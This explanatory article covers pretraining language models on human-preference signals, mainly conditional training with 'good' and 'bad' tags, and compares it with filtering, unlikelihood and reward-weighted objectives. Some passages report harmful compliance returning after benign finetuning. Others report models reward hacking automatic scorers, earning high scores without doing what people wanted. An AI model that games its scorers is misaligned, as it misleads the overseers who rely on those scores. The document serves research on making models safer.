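# Pretraining language models on human-preference signals, and controlling their modes of generation

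## Why put human preferences into pretraining

Pretraining with human preferences is a family of methods for training language models in which information about what people want from a model enters during the first and longest stage of training, and not only in the corrections that come later. A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it learns by next-token prediction: from the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training on a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network, from millions to hundreds of billions of them) so as to raise

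$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To write, the model samples a token from its own predictions, appends it, and predicts again.

Developers first run this procedure on an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the two usual parts of post-training. In supervised finetuning, the model trains on a small set of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty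 for drifting too far from where it started.

### Imitating the web

A crawler might save a forum page where someone has posted a Python function that crashes on an empty list. The first reply calls the poster an idiot. The second fixes the function and is signed with the writer's full name and phone number. The sum above weights every token on that page equally. A model is penalized as much for giving the insult a low probability as for giving the fix one, so training makes both more likely, along with the crashing function and the phone number. Models sometimes reproduce such details word for word. As Korbak argues, the objective conflicts with human preferences unless the training text is guaranteed to be what people want from an assistant.

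Bad code is the least obvious of these cases. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out that a model prompted with low-quality code will probably continue with low-quality code, even when the user wants high-quality code. The model is predicting correctly, because it has learned that code that starts out sloppy mostly stays sloppy.

### Correcting the model afterwards

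Developers usually leave pretraining as it is and deal with undesirable text afterwards. They can block output flagged by a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that sorts text into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", or they can rely on post-training. Korbak and colleagues hold that both methods have limits. Even the best output filters miss a good deal of undesirable text, and large models are slow to forget what they trained on, with larger models forgetting more slowly. On this view, the standard approach is roundabout because the model learns bad behaviour and then has to try to unlearn it.

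*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument under the slogan "alignment is not unlearning". It compares a model to an onion, where post-training can peel off risks in the outer layers but can't remove what the model absorbed early in pretraining, which lies near the core. In its experiments, models of 1.7 billion parameters all refused nearly every harmful request after safety tuning. The models were then trained further on school mathematics, which contained nothing harmful, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) of the conventionally pretrained model nearly quadrupled. It seems unlikely that mathematics taught the model to be harmful, so safety tuning had probably suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing it.

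Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why the covering should be thin. They treat a trained model as a compressor of its training data and ask what a small dose of new data does to it. In their derivation, compression of the alignment data deteriorates faster than compression of the pretraining data by a factor of order

$$k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{alignment}}|},$$

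which is a very large number in practice. So the model springs back towards its pretraining behaviour, and in their experiments the effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. The proof needs strong simplifications (a vocabulary of two symbols, datasets that don't overlap), and the direction of the result deserves more trust than its magnitude. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the pull is uneven: some finetuning examples trigger much more of the reversion than others. If volume of data is what holds a behaviour in place, then a preference signal spread over the pretraining corpus has volume on its side, and a post-training set never will.

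None of this settles how early the signal has to arrive. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied only when they introduced the safety data, which consisted of rewritten versions of harmful pages, refusals, and tags on unsafe text. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were often those that got this data after 20% or 60% of pretraining rather than from the start. With a decoding method that uses the tags, introducing it from the start was best. These results qualify the claim that earlier is better, but they are weaker evidence against the onion argument than they may seem, because the late starters had read only safe text before the safety data arrived and so had no bad behaviour to unlearn.

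### Deleting the bad text

Developers can try to keep a model from learning bad habits from web text by removing the bad text before training. A pretraining corpus is too large to sort by hand, so they use a classifier. A common choice is the Perspective API, which scores each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3 in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a study that pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. They note that "toxic" here means only that the classifier flagged a document, and that it also flags some neutral text.

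Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models produce less toxic text. It also made them worse at question answering across domains and at recognising toxicity, a skill needed for content moderation. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher text quality on average than documents with low ones. Books were the most toxic domain they measured and also one of the most useful to train on, so a toxicity filter removes knowledge along with abuse.

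The loss of variety affects some groups more than others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports prediction error on text about different groups before and after filtering the training data. The unfiltered model did about equally well on text about female and male actors (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, it did worse on text about the women than on text about the men. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and its prediction error rose the most. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces a related failure to the classifiers' training data, which associate African American English and mentions of minorities with toxicity. As a result, detoxified models get worse at understanding and continuing harmless text of that kind.

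The oddest drawback of training only on safe text is that it can make a model less safe. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the text that their classifier rated safest, its attack success rate after the mathematics finetuning went up from 38.8% to 43.8%. They conjecture that a model which has never seen unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. A five-point difference would be weak evidence on its own, but Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Maini's, later saw the same pattern. Among their base models under ordinary sampling, those trained on safe text throughout were the least safe.

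Working separately, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a more mechanical account in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They began with a toy transformer that had more features to represent than dimensions, so features had to share directions in its internal space. The rarer a feature was in training, the more its direction overlapped with those of unrelated features. Toxicity is a rare feature in a filtered corpus. They then trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the 4chan share from 0 to 25% of the corpus. More 4chan data made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to identify from their internal activations. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the toxic direction during generation, models trained with more 4chan data, up to a threshold,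 were less toxic than those trained only on clean text.

That result supports keeping bad text in the corpus, but it seems to conflict with the claim that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove. Perhaps erasing the behaviour from the weights is hard, while steering the model away from it at inference is feasible if the model represents it distinctly enough. Li and colleagues did not test in these experiments whether such steering survives further finetuning, so the onion argument still applies to anyone who hands the weights to others.

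### Keeping the text and marking it

The third option is to leave the text in and tell the model what kind of text it is. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data organisation LAION, compares this to film ratings and to the tags on story-sharing sites. A tag leaves a violent story on the site but lets readers know what is coming, so they can avoid it if they want. Korbak and colleagues favour a version called conditional training, based on experiments with 124-million-parameter models. This method puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code, and at inference the model starts from the "good" token.

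A model trained on marked text still learns to predict the insults, along with their label. Someone who took "alignment is not unlearning" literally would have to prefer deleting them. The case for marking is that the model learns to associate bad text with a tag that the developer controls, and so never acquires it as its ordinary way of writing. Marking also does not correct a biased classifier. It keeps harmless text in the corpus even when the classifier tags it wrongly, but a model told to produce "good" text will tend to avoid writing like it.

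The technique is older than its use for human preferences. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code at the head of every training sequence. The code $c$ becomes one more thing to condition on, and the rest of the procedure stays the same:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

CTRL's codes came from each text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, a particular section of Reddit or a web address, so nobody had to label anything by hand. The same opening words produce different text under different codes. Given "A knife" and the code for horror stories, the model writes about a scream and a weeping spider. With the code for reviews, it writes, "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." These codes don't record whether anyone wants more of a text. The closest CTRL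 comes to a preference signal is an extra code for a review's star rating.

Conditioning on how good something is came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Conventional methods predict the reward that an action will bring and choose accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) made the reward an input. Its method calculates how much reward the agent collected between any two moments in a record of past behaviour, good or bad, then trains a network to reproduce the action the agent took, given the situation and the command "get this much reward in this much time". Every stretch of experience is a correct example of *some* command, and a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the simplest form of the loss as $\|a - \pi(s, r)\|^2$, the squared distance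 between the recorded action $a$ and the network's output for situation $s$ and reward $r$. After training, one sets $r$ to the maximum.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The model reads a sequence of triples (reward still to come, state, action) and predicts the actions. At run time, the reward still to come starts at a chosen target, and the program subtracts each reward as it is earned. In one example, the model learns to find shortest paths on a small graph. It trains only on random walks, most of them inefficient, but produces optimal paths when the target is set to the highest possible return.

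To test whether the decision transformer merely copies the best part of its data, Chen and colleagues compared it with imitators trained on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the experience, which is effectively filtering. On most of the simulated robot-control tasks, it was competitive with the best of these imitators. It had trained on all the experience and could still focus on the good subset on request, without anyone having to find the right cut-off beforehand. The argument for tagging web text instead of deleting it is nearly the same, and Korbak and colleagues draw the parallel themselves, with a control token in place of the reward and a sentence in place of the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names trajectory stitching as the decision transformer's central limitation, meaning that it has difficulty joining good pieces of separate, mediocre attempts into something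 better than any of them. By analogy, a "good" token can be used to request text like the better part of the corpus, but there is no obvious reason to expect text better than that.

Modes of generation are recognisable ways of writing, each with its own distribution over text, that the same model can adopt depending on its input. Horror stories and product reviews are two modes. Polite prose and abuse can also be two modes, as can clean code and sloppy code. A control token can select a mode, but so can the rest of the input, as in the earlier example of the user with low-quality code. Suppose the model starts from a "good" token and the user then pastes in two hundred lines of careless code. Mode switching occurs if the model drops the requested mode and continues in the careless one. This can happen during the prompt or halfway through an answer.

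Whether marking is worth the effort therefore depends on how the signal gets into the training text, whether the model learns separate modes or just a weak association with a token, and whether the control still works at inference when the surrounding text favors different behavior.

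## Scoring and tagging the training text

Conditional training changes the training text but not the learning procedure. Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary prose and lines in Python code. An automatic scorer gives each segment a penalty. Segments with a penalty no higher than a threshold $t$ get a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" tag. Both tags are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model then learns by next-token prediction on the tagged sequence. At inference, the developer supplies a good tag and the model continues from it.

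The models had 124 million parameters, and each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The toxicity and personal-data experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the code experiments used 1.5 million Python files.

### From a document to a tagged sequence

Let $x^1, \dots, x^n$ be the segments of a document and $r(x^i)$ the penalty of segment $i$. The tag is

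$$c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } r(x^i) \le t, \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The paper states this in terms of a reward, which is the penalty with a minus sign, yet it lists thresholds of zero or above. Those values only make sense as upper limits on the penalty.) Training raises

$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log p_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \Big].$$

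The first term in the bracket teaches the model to predict a segment's tag from the preceding text, and therefore whether the segment will pass the scorer. After a page of abuse, for example, the model will predict another bad tag. The second term teaches the model to write the segment given its tag and everything before it.

Here is a shortened version of the forum page from the previous section, with invented toxicity scores and two possible thresholds.

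| Sentence | Score | Tag at $t = 0.00056$ | Tag at $t = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| My function crashes on an empty list. | 0.00054 | good | good |
| Only an idiot would write it that way. | 0.97 | bad | bad |
| Check the length before the loop. | 0.00080 | bad | good |

With the stricter threshold, and writing $s_1, s_2, s_3$ for the sentences, the model trains on the sequence good, $s_1$, bad, $s_2$, bad, $s_3$. The objective is the sum

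$$\begin{aligned} &\log p_\theta(\text{good}) + \log p_\theta(s_1 \mid \text{good}) \\ {}+{} &\log p_\theta(\text{bad} \mid \text{good}, s_1) + \log p_\theta(s_2 \mid \text{good}, s_1, \text{bad}) \\ {}+{} &\log p_\theta(\text{bad} \mid \text{good}, s_1, \text{bad}, s_2) + \log p_\theta(s_3 \mid \text{good}, s_1, \text{bad}, s_2, \text{bad}). \end{aligned}$$

Training on this sum makes the insult more likely right after a bad tag, and no term in the sum makes it less likely. The third sentence is a useful reply, but it also gets a bad tag because its score is a few ten-thousandths over the limit.

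Earlier methods tagged larger units. CTRL put its code at the start of a whole training sequence, and Rallio has users put their tags at the start of the input. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better. A likely reason is that a single tag for a whole document dilutes the signal. In a document of 200 sentences where one scores 0.97 and the rest score 0.0005, the average is about 0.005, nearly ten times the stricter limit above. A single tag would mark 199 harmless sentences as bad because of one insult, without showing the model which sentence was responsible.

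### Three automatic scorers

Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, a 124-million-parameter classifier trained on comments labelled by people. It outputs the probability that a text is toxic, which roughly means rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Because most of the training comments were short, the researchers applied Detoxify to single sentences rather than whole documents.

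Scrubadub looks for personal data. It uses fixed patterns to find details such as email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and web addresses, and a small language-processing model to find names of people, places and organisations. The penalty is the number of items it finds divided by the number of characters in the text. For example, "Ask Anna Kowalska on 555 0142." has 30 characters, so if Scrubadub finds both the name and the phone number, the penalty is 2/30, or about 0.067.

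The scorer for code is pycodestyle, which checks Python against PEP8, the language's official style guide. The penalty is the number of style violations per character. Each line gets its own score, but whether a line breaks a rule can depend on the lines before it.

All three scores are stand-ins for human preference. No person judged the training text, whose 3.32 billion tokens make up some 130 million sentences at about 25 tokens each. The toxicity scores draw on human judgement through the comments used to train Detoxify, while the code scores do so only in that people wrote the style guide.

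The scorer for personal data is the furthest from the human preference it stands in for. Few people would object to a model that writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but the sentence names a person and a place. The threshold for this task was zero, so detecting either name is enough to tag the sentence as bad, and dividing the score by length makes no difference to the tags. If the scorer worked exactly as described, the text tagged as good would contain no names, and a model that imitated it perfectly could not name a person or place, even in an encyclopedia article.

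The code scorer measures style and doesn't check whether the code is correct. A function that returns the wrong answer gets good tags throughout if its spacing is right, while any missing space after a comma earns a bad tag, even in a correct function. Good tags therefore don't guarantee the high-quality code that the user in the previous section wanted. Style could still carry some information about correctness, since tidy programmers may also be careful ones.

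Detoxify makes subtler mistakes because it scores each sentence alone. It may penalise a news report for quoting an insult in order to condemn it, and it can pass a polite sentence in the middle of a threatening letter.

The evaluation can't reveal these errors, because Korbak and colleagues scored the finished models' output with the same three programs that had tagged the training data. A low misalignment score means that the model has learned to produce text the scorer rates well, including text it rates well by mistake. The researchers acknowledge that such classifiers and rules are open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, and they suggest switching to better scorers as these become available. The danger is probably smaller in conditional training than in reinforcement learning, because conditional training imitates existing text and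 never searches for new text that fools the scorer. But the model still trains on any mistakes the scorer made in tagging the corpus.

### Where the threshold falls

The toxicity threshold was 0.00056, so a sentence counted as good only if the classifier gave it less than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic. In reply to a reader's question, Korbak and colleagues said they had tended towards cautious thresholds. They tagged about the safest 5% of sentences as good and the rest as bad.

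The settings of *kejian/cpsc-debug10*, an exploratory model that the paper does not report, give some idea of how sentences score on either side of that line. It used ten tags instead of two, with cut-offs at 0.00058, 0.00062, 0.00066, 0.00071, 0.00078 and so on up to 0.0103 and then 0.9992. The spacing suggests that each tag covers a tenth of the sentences, although the model's documentation doesn't confirm it. If so, half of all sentences score below 0.0008 and nine out of ten score below about 0.01. Nearly all "bad" sentences would then be as harmless to any human reader as the good ones, with scores that differ in the fourth decimal place.

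Such a strict threshold might still be sensible. If bad tags on harmless text cost little, because the model still learns from that text, then a developer may as well keep the good category very clean. The cost falls on the kinds of writing that the classifier slightly distrusts. With toxicity classifiers, as *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found, these often include African American English and mentions of minorities. For any dialect $d$, Bayes' rule gives

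$$\frac{p(d \mid \text{good})}{p(d)} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid d)}{p(\text{good})}.$$

Suppose 5% of all sentences pass but only 1% of the sentences in some dialect do. The dialect's share of the good text is then a fifth of its share of the corpus. The 1% figure is invented, but even a very small bias in the classifier could cause this kind of underrepresentation. A classifier that rated the dialect's harmless sentences at 0.0007 instead of 0.0005 would call none of them toxic, so it would look nearly unbiased by ordinary standards, but it would still exclude them all from the good category.

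Korbak and colleagues used the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, which was trained on a dataset designed for measuring unintended bias in toxicity classification. This is a reason to expect fewer gross errors, but a weaker reason to trust the ranking that decides the tags, which is among sentences the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless.

### What scoring costs

The scorer has to be run over the entire corpus before training starts. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring the token with a model of the same size. Detoxify is as large as the language models in these experiments, so scoring the toxicity corpus must have taken roughly a third of the computation of one training run. With the same scorer and a language model of 7 billion parameters, the share would fall to about 0.6%.

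Korbak and colleagues expect scoring to take little compute, since a scorer can be much smaller than the language model and developers can compress it further. A reader of their summary guessed that scoring with a previous-generation language model would take 10% of the training compute, and that a small classifier would take less. Korbak and colleagues also mention that Google's PaLM 2 had good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

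The scores can also be reused in any number of training runs, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback requires scoring new output in every run. The *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub*, from the same project, describes a format in which each document is a list of sentences with a score for each. The threshold is a training setting, so a developer can change it without rescoring the corpus. However, Korbak and colleagues concede that tagging a corpus takes many more calls to the scorer than reinforcement learning does, and they doubt that tagging can match reinforcement learning's sample efficiency in producing a usable assistant.

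When Korbak and colleagues added the tags to models that had already trained on ordinary text, both capability and alignment dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens. This happened even though they started each tag's internal representation at the average of all the other tokens' representations, plus a little noise.

### What a perfectly trained model would do

Imagine a model with so much data and capacity that it learns the true frequencies of the tagged corpus. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it writes segment $x$ after a good tag is

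$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(\text{good})}.$$

Since the model also sees the preceding text $h$, every term should really be conditional on $h$. With a hard threshold, $p(\text{good} \mid x, h)$ is 1 for an acceptable segment and 0 for any other, which leaves

$$p(x \mid \text{good}, h) = \begin{cases} p(x \mid h) \,/\, p(\text{good} \mid h) & \text{if } r(x) \le t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

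Suppose that only three replies ever follow the complaint about the crashing function. "Test whether the list is empty" has probability 0.6, "Please post the full error message" has 0.1 and the insult has 0.3. If the scorer passes the first two and rejects the insult, then after a good tag the first two have probabilities $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.1/0.7 \approx 0.14$, and the insult has probability 0. The first reply is still six times as likely as the second. A good tag removes the replies the scorer rejects but keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so it gives no extra weight to a better answer over a worse one when both are polite.

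Korbak's thesis treats alignment in general as conditioning a prior, the pretrained model, on evidence about human preferences. Conditional training does this most literally, because the model learns to imitate the conditioned distribution directly.

The same rule applies to the bad tag. If 95% of sentences are bad, the tag can multiply a bad sentence's overall probability by at most $1/0.95$, an increase of about 5%, so an ideal model's bad mode would be nearly indistinguishable from ordinary web text. Yet Korbak and colleagues told a reader that their models tend to write toxic text after a bad tag, though not always. They gave no numbers, so this may only mean that toxic text eventually appears. If the tendency is strong, the models have learned a stronger association between the bad tag and toxic text than the tagging justifies.

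The formula also helps with the trade-off between capability and alignment. Korbak and colleagues chose the threshold by weighing the misalignment score against the model's distance from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that served as their yardstick of general ability. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{GPT-3}} \left[ \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x)}{p_\theta(x \mid \text{good})} \right],$$

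which measures how improbable the model finds text that GPT-3 wrote. A stricter threshold makes the good category cleaner and also smaller, so the model gets less practice at writing in it and less of GPT-3's output belongs to it. For the ideal model the divergence would be infinite, because GPT-3 sometimes writes sentences over the limit and the ideal model gives those a probability of zero. So the most obedient model possible would get the worst possible capability score. Korbak and colleagues are aware that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, and they also tested their models on ordinary benchmarks. But part of the apparent cost of a strict threshold is just the model doing as it was asked.

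### Tags during generation

The formula covers only one segment, but most answers are longer. An ideal model would write a good first sentence and then sample the next tag at the frequencies in the corpus, so it would usually produce a bad one. Korbak and colleagues prevent this by blocking unwanted tags, setting their probability to zero at every step of generation.

For code, they block only the bad tag. The model can produce a good tag before each new line, and a script removes these tags from the finished program. For toxicity and personal data, they block both tags after the opening one, so every sentence after the first is untagged. Two released models have matching settings. *angry_kilby*, a toxicity model, blocks both tags, while kejian's *final-conditional*, a code model, blocks only one.

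During training, a random 1% of sentences get no tag, so untagged text is not entirely new to the model. Korbak and colleagues left out these tags because GPT-3's text has none, and they suspected that such text would be unfamiliar to a model trained with a tag before every sentence. Leaving out 1% of the tags brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3, with a negligible loss of alignment. The exact percentage does not seem critical, since *angry_kilby* uses 1%, *kejian/cpsc-debug10* uses 5% and *final-conditional* uses 10%.

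For toxicity and personal data, blocking both tags means that the good tag should, in theory, control only the first sentence. At the end of a sentence, the model gives a tag a probability of about 99%. Blocking the tags leaves only the remaining 1%, which the model learned from the untagged sentences. The program chose those sentences at random, regardless of score, so an ideal model would continue with ordinary corpus text. The opening tag would not change this, because it records only whether the first sentence passed the scorer, and the words of that sentence already determine that, so the rest of the answer would be whatever usually follows such a sentence.

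The samples in the experiments were up to 128 tokens long, enough for several sentences, and on average they were still far less toxic than an ordinary model's. An ideal model would also show some of this reduction, since a clean sentence is more likely than an abusive one to have clean neighbours. The real models may also have learned to keep following the last tag when later sentences have none. Two untagged sentences in a row occur in only about one in ten thousand pairs, so a small model has little opportunity to learn that a missing tag means nothing. This behaviour would be helpful, but the training objective doesn't require it. The method used for code is better justified, because there the model can repeat the tag at every line.

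When there is a prompt, the developer also has to decide whether the tag goes before or after it. In their tests with adversarial prompts, Korbak and colleagues put the good tag before the prompt. Strictly speaking, the tag then describes the first sentence of the prompt, which the model didn't write and which may be vile. The settings of *final-conditional* and *kejian/cpsc-debug10* include tests with the tag between the prompt and the answer. That order fits the training format better, since a tag in the corpus always describes the text right after it.

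### Marking compared with deletion

Suppose a developer deletes the bad segments from the prediction targets instead of tagging them, but keeps them as context. With unlimited data, the model learns how likely each acceptable segment is in each context. This is the same distribution, $p(x \mid \text{good}, h)$, that the ideal tagged model uses after a good tag, so training on the bad segments adds nothing to the good mode in this limit.

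Any advantage of tagging must therefore come from real models having limited data, and from what they learn by reading the segments that deletion would remove. The potential advantage is large with the toxicity threshold, because the good sentences, if they are of average length, contain only about 166 million of the 3.32 billion tokens. A model trained on those alone would have to learn grammar, facts and the habits of written argument from a twentieth of the text. The tagged model learns them from all of it, and since almost all "bad" sentences are harmless, most of what it learns from them is also useful in the good mode. Korbak and colleagues describe this as decoupling representation learning from generation.

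Deleting the bad segments from the documents would also deprive the model of examples of acceptable text following abuse. With a threshold of 0.01, the tagged forum page contains an insult, then a good tag, then a helpful reply. If the developer deletes the insult, the reply directly follows the question. Maini and colleagues suspected this kind of gap in the training data when their model trained on only the safest text turned out less safe.

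What the model learns from bad text can also leak into the good mode. The same parameters produce an insult after a bad tag and a polite reply after a good one, and the only difference in the context is that one token. An ideal model would give the insult zero probability after a good tag, but a model with 124 million parameters gives it some small probability, which depends on how well the model has learned to condition on the tag.

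## Other training objectives that use the same scores, and how they compare

A developer who has scored a corpus can use the scores without adding control tokens to the text. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training, which adds them, with four objectives that don't. One drops bad text, another lowers its probability, and the other two give it less weight. A model trained with any of these four has no separate good mode to request, so its default output has to be acceptable.

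As in the previous section, $r(x^i)$ is the scorer's penalty for segment $i$, and $t$ is the highest penalty that still counts as good.

### Dropping the document

Document filtering averages the penalties of a document's $n$ segments and trains on the document only if the average is low enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x^i) \le t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

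The model doesn't train on any part of a rejected document, including its good segments. The toxicity threshold was 0.00078, so a single insult would usually get a document rejected. If one sentence scores 0.97 and the rest score 0.0006, the document needs about 5,400 sentences to keep its average within the threshold. Filtering would remove the forum page from the earlier sections, including its useful reply.

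The researchers told a reader that they kept the best-scoring 25% of documents. Training still ran for 3.32 billion tokens, so the model trained on those documents about four times. It learned nothing from the other three quarters and, as with any method that deletes documents, got little practice at continuing politely after abuse.

### Pushing bad text down

Unlikelihood training imitates good segments as usual. In a bad segment, it lowers the probability of each token:

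$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\, r(x^i) \le t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\, r(x^i) > t} \; \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big).$$

Here $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how hard the objective pushes.

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the wrong words. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is $1-p$, while the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. Unlikelihood training maximizes $\log(1-p)$ for tokens in bad segments, so it pushes each token down in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. In "Only an idiot would write it that way", the model might give "way" a probability of 0.6 and "idiot" a probability of 0.001. Training would then push down "way" 600 times as hard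 as "idiot".

This can damage a model's ordinary English, especially when the threshold is strict. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00078 with $\alpha = 1$. Judging by the cut-offs of the exploratory ten-tag model in the previous section, about half of all sentences score above that threshold, so the objective would lower the probability of half the corpus, nearly all of it harmless. It would also do little to suppress a surname or a phone number, because the model usually assigns those particular tokens a low probability already.

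### Giving bad text less weight

Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but multiplies each segment's contribution by a weight that shrinks as the penalty grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i} e^{-r(x^i)/\beta}\, \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights differ sharply, and a large one makes them nearly equal. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 1, so a harmless sentence has a weight of almost 1 and an insult that scores 0.97 has a weight of $e^{-0.97} \approx 0.38$. The model still learns to write the insult, but training gives it less weight. A perfectly trained model would produce text in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{-r(x)/\beta}$. In the previous section's example of three possible replies, the insult's probability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.14, whereas the ideal conditional model gives it a probability of 0 after a good tag.

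For personal data and code, $\beta$ was 10, and the penalties are much smaller because they are measured in items per character. "Ask Anna Kowalska on 555 0142." has a penalty of 0.067 and therefore a weight of 0.993, which makes training on it almost the same as ordinary training. A smaller $\beta$ would have had a much stronger effect. At 0.1, the weight of the insult would be about 0.00006. Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ from the values they tried, based on the misalignment score and the distance from GPT-3. Their results are therefore evidence against the method at these settings, but weaker evidence against weighting in general.

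Advantage-weighted regression compares each segment's reward, $-r(x^i)$, with the reward that the model expected. A second output of the network, $V_\theta$, estimates the reward at every token, and the difference is the advantage, $A(x^i_j) = -r(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{A(x^i_j)/\beta} \log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \big[V_\theta(x^i_j) + r(x^i)\big]^2,$$

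where the second sum trains the estimate and $\alpha$ now balances the two parts.

Partway down a page of abuse, the estimate might be $-0.9$. With $\beta = 1$, another insult scored at 0.97 then gets a weight of 0.93, which is high for an insult, but a polite sentence in the same place gets about 2.5. The polite sentence still counts 2.6 times as much, as it does in reward-weighted regression. The two methods give the same ratios whenever the estimate depends only on the text before a token, because subtracting it then multiplies the weights of all possible next tokens by the same factor. With the same $\beta$, perfect training would therefore produce the same model under either method. This makes it unsurprising that the two did about equally badly.

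### The comparison in 2023

Korbak and colleagues tested the other objectives in the same setting as conditional training. The models had 124 million parameters, which was small even for 2023, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens for each of the three tasks. The researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and averaged the scorer's penalties.

On toxicity, the model with ordinary training scored 0.0141 and the conditional model 0.0011, a thirteenfold reduction. If every sample were either certainly toxic or certainly harmless, this would be a drop from about 58 toxic samples in 4,096 to four or five. The real gap may be wider, because Detoxify gives most harmless sentences scores between 0.0005 and 0.0008. If whole samples score like single sentences, the conditional model's average was close to the lowest possible. The worst samples improved by a similar factor.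 Toxicity scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended.

Filtering was the strongest alternative, and it did better than conditional training on Python style. The two regression methods lowered the misalignment score only slightly. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on Python style or personal data. For code, $\alpha$ was only 0.01, which gave the unlikelihood penalty very little weight. For personal data $\alpha$ was 1, and the more likely explanation is that names and numbers were too unpredictable for the penalty to work well.

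The measure of capability was divergence from GPT-3 or, for code, from Codex, an OpenAI model with 12 billion parameters. Conditional training was the only one of the five objectives on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other objective beat it on both alignment and capability. By this measure, filtering lost the most capability on personal data and code.

The benchmark results were more mixed. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the conditional models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones. The researchers also finetuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Finetuning shows how much useful structure a model learned in pretraining, regardless of what it tends to write.

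| Objective | What happens to bad text | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | imitated | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | imitated after a bad tag | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Document filtering | dropped with its document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | pushed down | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | less weight than better text in the same place | 66.0 | 72.7 |
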